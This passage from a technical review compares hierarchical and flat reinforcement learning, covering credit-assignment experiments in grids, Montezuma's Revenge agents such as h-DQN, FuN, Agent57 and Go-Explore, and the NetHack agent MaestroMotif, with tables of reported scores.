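The 2019 results suggest that credit assignment plays a modest role in hierarchy's success, and that a flat learner can get the same benefit from multi-step updates. De Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) reached a conclusion more favourable to hierarchy in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They used tables instead of neural networks, in small grids and mazes where moves always succeed and the only reward is at the goal. They ran each learner with 200 random seeds.

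In this hierarchy, each higher level chooses a cell for the level below, which has three decisions to reach it. The learner relabels past attempts with the cells it actually reached. If it walks through cells A, B, C and D, it can record that "go to D" would have been a valid high-level choice at A, B or C. If D is the goal, its value then passes to all three cells in one update, without going through the primitive actions in between.

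A flat learner can also pass values back over several steps, but if it took a random exploratory action on the way, the reward that followed does not show what its best policy would have earned. The methods in this study therefore cut the chain of steps at any action that was not the best one according to the current estimates. A high-level update has no chain of primitive actions to check.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched how far each learner could send a reward back. The flat learner used nine-step updates, the two-level learner used three updates of three steps each, and the three-level learner used one update of nine steps. They adjusted the discount factors to match. They also trained the hierarchical learners on data that a flat policy had collected, so that hierarchy could not help with exploration. The hierarchical learners still needed fewer steps to reach the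 goal in tests.

The hierarchy explored worse than the flat learner in many cases. In an open 20 × 20 grid with three-step updates, the flat learner needed about 3,100 steps on average to find the first reward, while the three-level learner needed about 8,000. The lower levels had quickly learned to reach familiar cells, and the top level, which had not learned anything yet, sent them back to those cells at random. In a 10 × 10 maze, the four-level learner was faster than the flat learner, but the two-level learner was slower.

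### Why the two studies differ

The matching in the 2022 study was less exact than it looks. The flat policy takes a random action 25% of the time. If only one of the four actions is best, three-quarters of those random actions are not the best one, so about 19% of all its actions cut the update short. A nine-step update reaches its full length only if the next eight actions are all the best ones, which happens about 19% of the time. The three-level learner's nine-step jump has no such restriction. de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that this cutting prevents an exact match.

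The flat learners in the 2019 study used the simplest multi-step updates, which add up the rewards whether or not the actions were the best ones. These updates make the estimates less accurate but always carry rewards the full distance, which might have helped a flat learner close some of the gap in the grids. This is uncertain, because De Vries and colleagues report that less careful updates did worse for their flat learner in early trials. Their flat learners that sent rewards back furthest did come close to the hierarchical ones, especially in the smaller grids.

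The kind of reward also matters. In the grids, the learner learns nothing until it reaches the goal, and how fast it improves then depends on how fast that single reward spreads through the table. The ant gets a reward at every step, so it depends less on reward information from distant states and more on experience that leads it out of the dead end. The studies also measure different things. One measures whether a learner solves a hard task within ten million steps, and the other measures how quickly it improves over 50 rounds of training on a task that every learner eventually solves.

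The hierarchical learner in the grids may have another advantage, because it practises reaching every cell it passes through and can combine pieces of different journeys into a new route. De Vries and colleagues describe this as a kind of stitching and are not sure that anyone can measure it separately from the updates. They do not regard the method as practical, because it needs a table for every possible target cell at every level.

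Both studies leave out transfer between tasks, which Klissarov and colleagues list as a main benefit of hierarchy, along with exploration and credit assignment. Nachum and colleagues say their experiments could not detect this benefit.

### Which theorems fit

The ant results agree best with the theory of exploration. Li and colleagues proved that skills can make the first success easier to find while making it harder to learn from experience, and the shadow agent experiment suggests the same. The agreement is loose, because their theorems assume sparse rewards, a finite set of actions and moves that always succeed, and the bounds on cover time describe a random walk with no reward, whereas the ant gets a misleading one.

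Mann and Mannor's theorem that long options make value estimates converge in fewer sweeps fits the finding about multi-step updates, because an update that spans several steps reduces the error in the same way whether or not an option chose the actions. De Vries and colleagues' results also fit this finding, and suggest that hierarchy can still be the better way to get long updates when a flat learner has to use shorter ones.

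Neither study tests the theorems about repeated subproblems, although HIRO seems to rely on repetition. The original version hides the ant's horizontal position from the low-level policy, so a way of walking that works at the start of the corridor also works at the end. The flat learners had to learn that walking is the same everywhere. The shadow agent had the position as an input and still nearly matched HIRO, so hiding it was probably not essential for learning from good data. Hiding it may have mattered more when the ant was first learning to walk.

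Exploration and multi-step updates accounted for most of the gap between hierarchical and flat methods in the ant experiments, but Zhou and Kao pointed out that these factors cannot explain why HIQL outperforms flat methods in offline learning.

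## Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack: what hierarchy won and what flat methods matched

The ant's reward was misleading, but it came at every step, whereas a player of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge can go hundreds of steps without earning a point. The player guides an explorer through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. In the first room the explorer has to climb down ladders and cross to a key, worth 100 points, and then carry it to a door, worth another 300. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random moves earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

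### A list of objects to reach

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, and the best deep learning system before 2016 averaged about 4 points. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan et al., 2016) presented h-DQN, a two-level version of DQN that scored about 400 by taking the key and opening a door. Its high-level policy picks an object on the screen, such as a ladder, the key or a door. Its low-level policy sees the last four frames with that object's position marked, and earns an artificial reward if the player's character reaches the object.

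The researchers built an object detector for this purpose, so the agent had information from the start about which places in the room might matter. For 2.3 million steps the high-level policy picked objects at random while the low-level policy trained. The two then trained together for about two million more. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player leaves the first room only once every few million steps. A flat learner that explored at random would therefore have left the room only once or twice in the same number of steps.

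*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent, FuN, that does not use h-DQN's detector. Its "manager" learns its own representation of the game and sets a direction in which that representation should change over the next ten steps. Its "worker" receives the game's reward plus an artificial one for moving the representation in that direction. FuN visited several rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. Two of the subgoals it learned in the first room, a ladder and the key, were in roughly the same places as subgoals from h-DQN's detector.

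The flat baseline, a network with a memory for past frames, took more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points and then made no progress until about 900 million. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps. That gain is small next to the effect of the detector, since h-DQN needed only about four million steps for the same room. FuN and h-DQN differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

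FuN's manager also used a higher discount factor on Montezuma's Revenge than the flat baseline did, 0.999 against 0.99. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value at 0.999 and 5% at 0.99. Vezhnevets and colleagues matched the discounts on other Atari games. In those tests, the best FuN agent scored about seven times as high as the best flat agent on Frostbite, but flat agents did better on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout.

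### Rewards for novelty

A flat method was already ahead of FuN when FuN appeared. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues had added a bonus for rarely seen images to DQN. The resulting agent had an average score of 3,700, according to Burda and colleagues, and explored 15 rooms in its best run. Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledged this significant advance and suggested combining such bonuses with FuN.

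Burda and colleagues then proposed a simpler bonus, random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent has seen. It predicts well for familiar images and poorly for new ones, so its error can serve as a reward for novelty.

With this bonus, the flat method PPO averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, compared with an average human score of 4,753. Without the bonus, PPO averaged 2,497, about as much as FuN at its best. Burda and colleagues note that several other flat methods had reliably reached 2,500 without special exploration. An agent that received only the bonus, and not the game's own points, still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

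The score depended heavily on the choice of bonus, and it fell to 400 when the researchers instead rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next image. The game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so an agent standing at the edge of a room can't predict which room it will see next. The agent learned to go back and forth between two rooms because the bonus for doing so never ran out.

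Random network distillation rarely finished the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points. The problem requires planning over the whole level, which is the purpose of a high-level policy, but neither h-DQN nor FuN got far enough to face it.

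Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built on this work in *Agent57*. Their agent trains 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on novelty. At the start of each episode, a simple rule selects one of them, favouring those that have recently scored well. Agent57 was the first program to beat the average human score on all 57 Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 9,352 points, while a related agent with the same selection rule but no novelty reward scored 3,000, and MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model, scored 0.

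The selection rule resembles a high-level policy, but it chooses once per episode and sets only how heavily the agent weights novelty and future rewards, not which subtask to pursue. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score on the last of the 57 games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that its successor, MEME, which also has no subtasks, reached the same milestone in 390 million.

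### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that learners with novelty bonuses go wrong in two ways. They forget how to get back to promising places, and the random moves they make on the way often stop them from arriving. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a place from the archive, preferring promising ones.
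2. It returns there, in the basic version by reloading a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there at random, repeating its previous move 95% of the time.
4. It adds any new places to the archive.

The program compares coarse, shrunken versions of the screen to decide whether two situations count as the same place. The search produces a list of button presses that works only if the game responds identically each time. A second phase therefore uses the recordings as demonstrations to train a flat policy that can handle random disturbances. That policy averaged 43,791 points.

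When Ecoffet and colleagues instead defined a place by the room, the explorer's position, the game level and the keys held, the average score rose 40-fold to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. They achieved this gain by adding knowledge of what matters in the game, without a second level of policy.

A third version of Go-Explore returns to the chosen place with a goal-conditioned policy instead of reloading a saved state. The policy follows a chain of intermediate goals taken from the best earlier route. With the same game knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 points. The method resembles a goal-conditioned hierarchy, although a fixed rule picks the destination and no high-level policy learns from the score. After arriving, the agent either moved at random or kept setting itself nearby or random goals. Setting goals led it to more than four times as many new places as moving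 at random. Subgoals therefore helped exploration here, as they did for the ants.

Returning to previously visited states also worked on a simulated task where a novelty bonus failed. A robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only at the end. A flat learner with a bonus for rarely visited places, using Go-Explore's definition of a place, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions in a fiftieth as many frames, and the policies it trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials.

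| Agent | Average score | What it had to start with |
|---|---|---|
| h-DQN, hierarchical | about 400 | Detector for objects on the screen |
| FuN, hierarchical | up to 2,600 | No game knowledge |
| PPO, flat, no bonus | 2,497 | No game knowledge |
| PPO with random network distillation, flat | 8,152 | No game knowledge |
| Agent57, flat | 9,352 | No game knowledge |
| Go-Explore, flat final policy | 43,791 | Saved simulator states |
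| Go-Explore with goal-conditioned policy | 97,728 | Room, position, level and keys |
| Go-Explore, flat final policy | 1,731,645 | Saved states, room, position, level and keys |

These scores are only roughly comparable. The FuN figure averages the best five of 100 training runs, and Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57 played an easier, mostly predictable version of the game. Training also grew from h-DQN's four million steps to billions of frames.

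### Five skills for NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game. Players must explore, fight, eat, trade and do much else over very long episodes. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) built a NetHack agent with five skills, which they described in plain English. The Discoverer explores the current level and fights monsters, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

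The language model Llama 3.1 turned these descriptions into options. For each skill, it compared pairs of game situations and picked the one that better fitted the description. The researchers trained a reward function to match those choices. A larger version of the model then wrote short programs that decide when each skill may start and when it must stop, and another that chooses among the skills during training, following instructions such as to alternate between going down and going up.

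PPO trains the five skills in a single network that takes the current skill as an extra input. A user then describes a task in words, and the language model writes a new program that picks skills to carry it out. The skills need no further training.

The comparison agents were a language model that chose every move itself, two flat agents that each learned from a reward generated from the task's description, and PPO with direct access to the task's reward and the game score. The better of the two generated rewards came from Motif, which also produced the rewards for the skills. The table gives success rates in percent.

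| Place to reach | MaestroMotif | Motif | PPO with task reward and score | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46 | 9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Delphi | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minetown | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three harder tasks each combined several steps. One was to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then travel to the Delphi. MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.9% of attempts at that task, and in 7.1% and 24.8% of attempts at the other two. The language model and the agents with generated rewards never completed any of the three.

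Most skills failed to learn when each trained in separate episodes, because the agent rarely reached a shop or an altar without help from the simpler skills. Giving each skill its own output layer also ruined performance, perhaps because the Discoverer ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper and its updates interfered with the other skills. Networks with several outputs also did worse in the ant experiments.

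### What the knowledge was worth

People supplied a large part of MaestroMotif's solution. They chose the five skills and suggested how to alternate them. For the task with the meal, their instructions explained how the dungeon's branches connect, where to look for food and which skill would find it. They also had to choose what information to give the language model. When the descriptions it received left out the player's statistics, such as the current dungeon level, performance fell to almost 30% of its full value.

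Klissarov and colleagues tested whether this knowledge alone explained the result. They gave the same information, including the program for choosing skills, to Motif and to the language model that plays by itself. Neither improved noticeably. Motif still reached the Gnomish Mines 9% of the time, and the language model rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The knowledge helped only an agent that could act on it one subtask at a time.

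The experiment did not test a two-level agent that has to discover its own skills. It also included no flat agent with an exploration method like random network distillation or Go-Explore, so it can't show that a flat agent with strong exploration would fail. Such agents have done well on simpler NetHack tasks. For example, Klissarov and colleagues list NovelD, a novelty bonus from 2021, among the methods that solved the task of finding a staircase.

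Part of the gain probably comes from memory. The meal task requires the agent to remember whether it has visited the Mines and eaten, and the program that chooses skills records this in a few variables. The flat agents would have had to learn what to remember from a reward they never received. As with the fetching robot, a flat policy could in principle take the same variables as input.

### Where the theorems' assumptions break

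Both games are far from the problems in the theorems, many of which assume a small number of states. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has only 24 rooms, but the right move also depends on which of the four keys the explorer has taken and which of the six doors are open. That makes up to 24 × 2⁴ × 2⁶ = 24,576 high-level states, before counting other objects or later levels. The agent also can't see the full state on the screen.

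Both games also lack the identical rooms or levels that Jonsson and colleagues' theorem requires. The rooms of Montezuma's Revenge have different layouts and traps, so an agent can pool what it learns about walking, jumping and climbing, but not what it learns about whole rooms. NetHack's levels change from game to game, but stairs, shops and altars reappear. The Descender can use its experience on every level, even though no two work exactly alike.

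The known cases of efficient two-level learning involve subtasks that always end in one particular state. In one of h-DQN's test games, the explorer ran into a skull on its way to the key and died, so the subtask did not always end at the key. The problem is subtler in NetHack, where one early level has two staircases down, one to the Gnomish Mines and the other deeper into the main dungeon. Taking either staircase is equally good for the Descender, but the results are very different for the task. MaestroMotif's program handles this by checking which branch the agent has reached and sending it back up to try again if it is in the wrong one.

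Khorasani and colleagues assume that a subgoal, once achieved, stays achieved. This assumption fails for the keys, because opening one door uses up a key that the explorer may need for another.

NetHack tasks that require reaching a place either succeed or fail, so they fit the definition of sparse reward, with a total of at most 1. Scores in Montezuma's Revenge have no such limit. Dividing every score by 1,731,645 would make the best Go-Explore agent's average 1, but solving the first room would then be worth only about 0.00023. For a guarantee to be informative about that room, ε would have to be at least that small, making 1/ε² about 19 million or more.

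Li and colleagues' theory of compressible solutions assumes that moves have predictable results, as they do in the original Atari games. It also fits Montezuma's Revenge because every game begins in the same place, so a single memorised sequence of moves can solve it. The first phase of Go-Explore finds such a sequence. In NetHack, a memorised sequence is useless in the next game, so skills have to respond to what the agent sees.

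### Breakthroughs without skills

Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that most major breakthroughs in reinforcement learning had not used skills. Their examples were Agent57, the training of language models on human preferences, and two programs that discovered faster algorithms, AlphaTensor for multiplying matrices and AlphaDev for sorting. They suggested that few people use skills because skills sometimes fail to help and nobody can predict when.

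The Atari example needs a qualification because, as Vezhnevets and colleagues point out, all successful Atari agents repeat each chosen action, usually for four frames, which is a simple macroaction. These repeated actions replace the single-frame actions, so the agent makes a quarter as many decisions with no more choices at each one. This avoids the drawback of extra skills that Li and colleagues identify in their theorems.

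Hierarchical agents have had clearer successes since 2024, including MaestroMotif, Scalable Option Learning on NetHack, and SHARSA on the eight-cube task. But the flat method DCRL led in the humanoid maze in 2026, and the language-model agents of Xu and colleagues kept a single policy. As of late 2026, hierarchical methods do better on some long tasks, but flat methods remain strong competitors.

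Hierarchical agents can also have an advantage in learning later tasks, which a score on one game does not measure. Vezhnevets and colleagues took agents trained with each action repeated four times and continued their training without the repeats. The transferred FuN agent did better than every other agent tested, including FuN trained from scratch. The flat agent benefited from its earlier training on only one game, Ms. Pacman. MaestroMotif reused its five skills on all nine test tasks, whereas the competing methods that required training needed several days of GPU time for each task.
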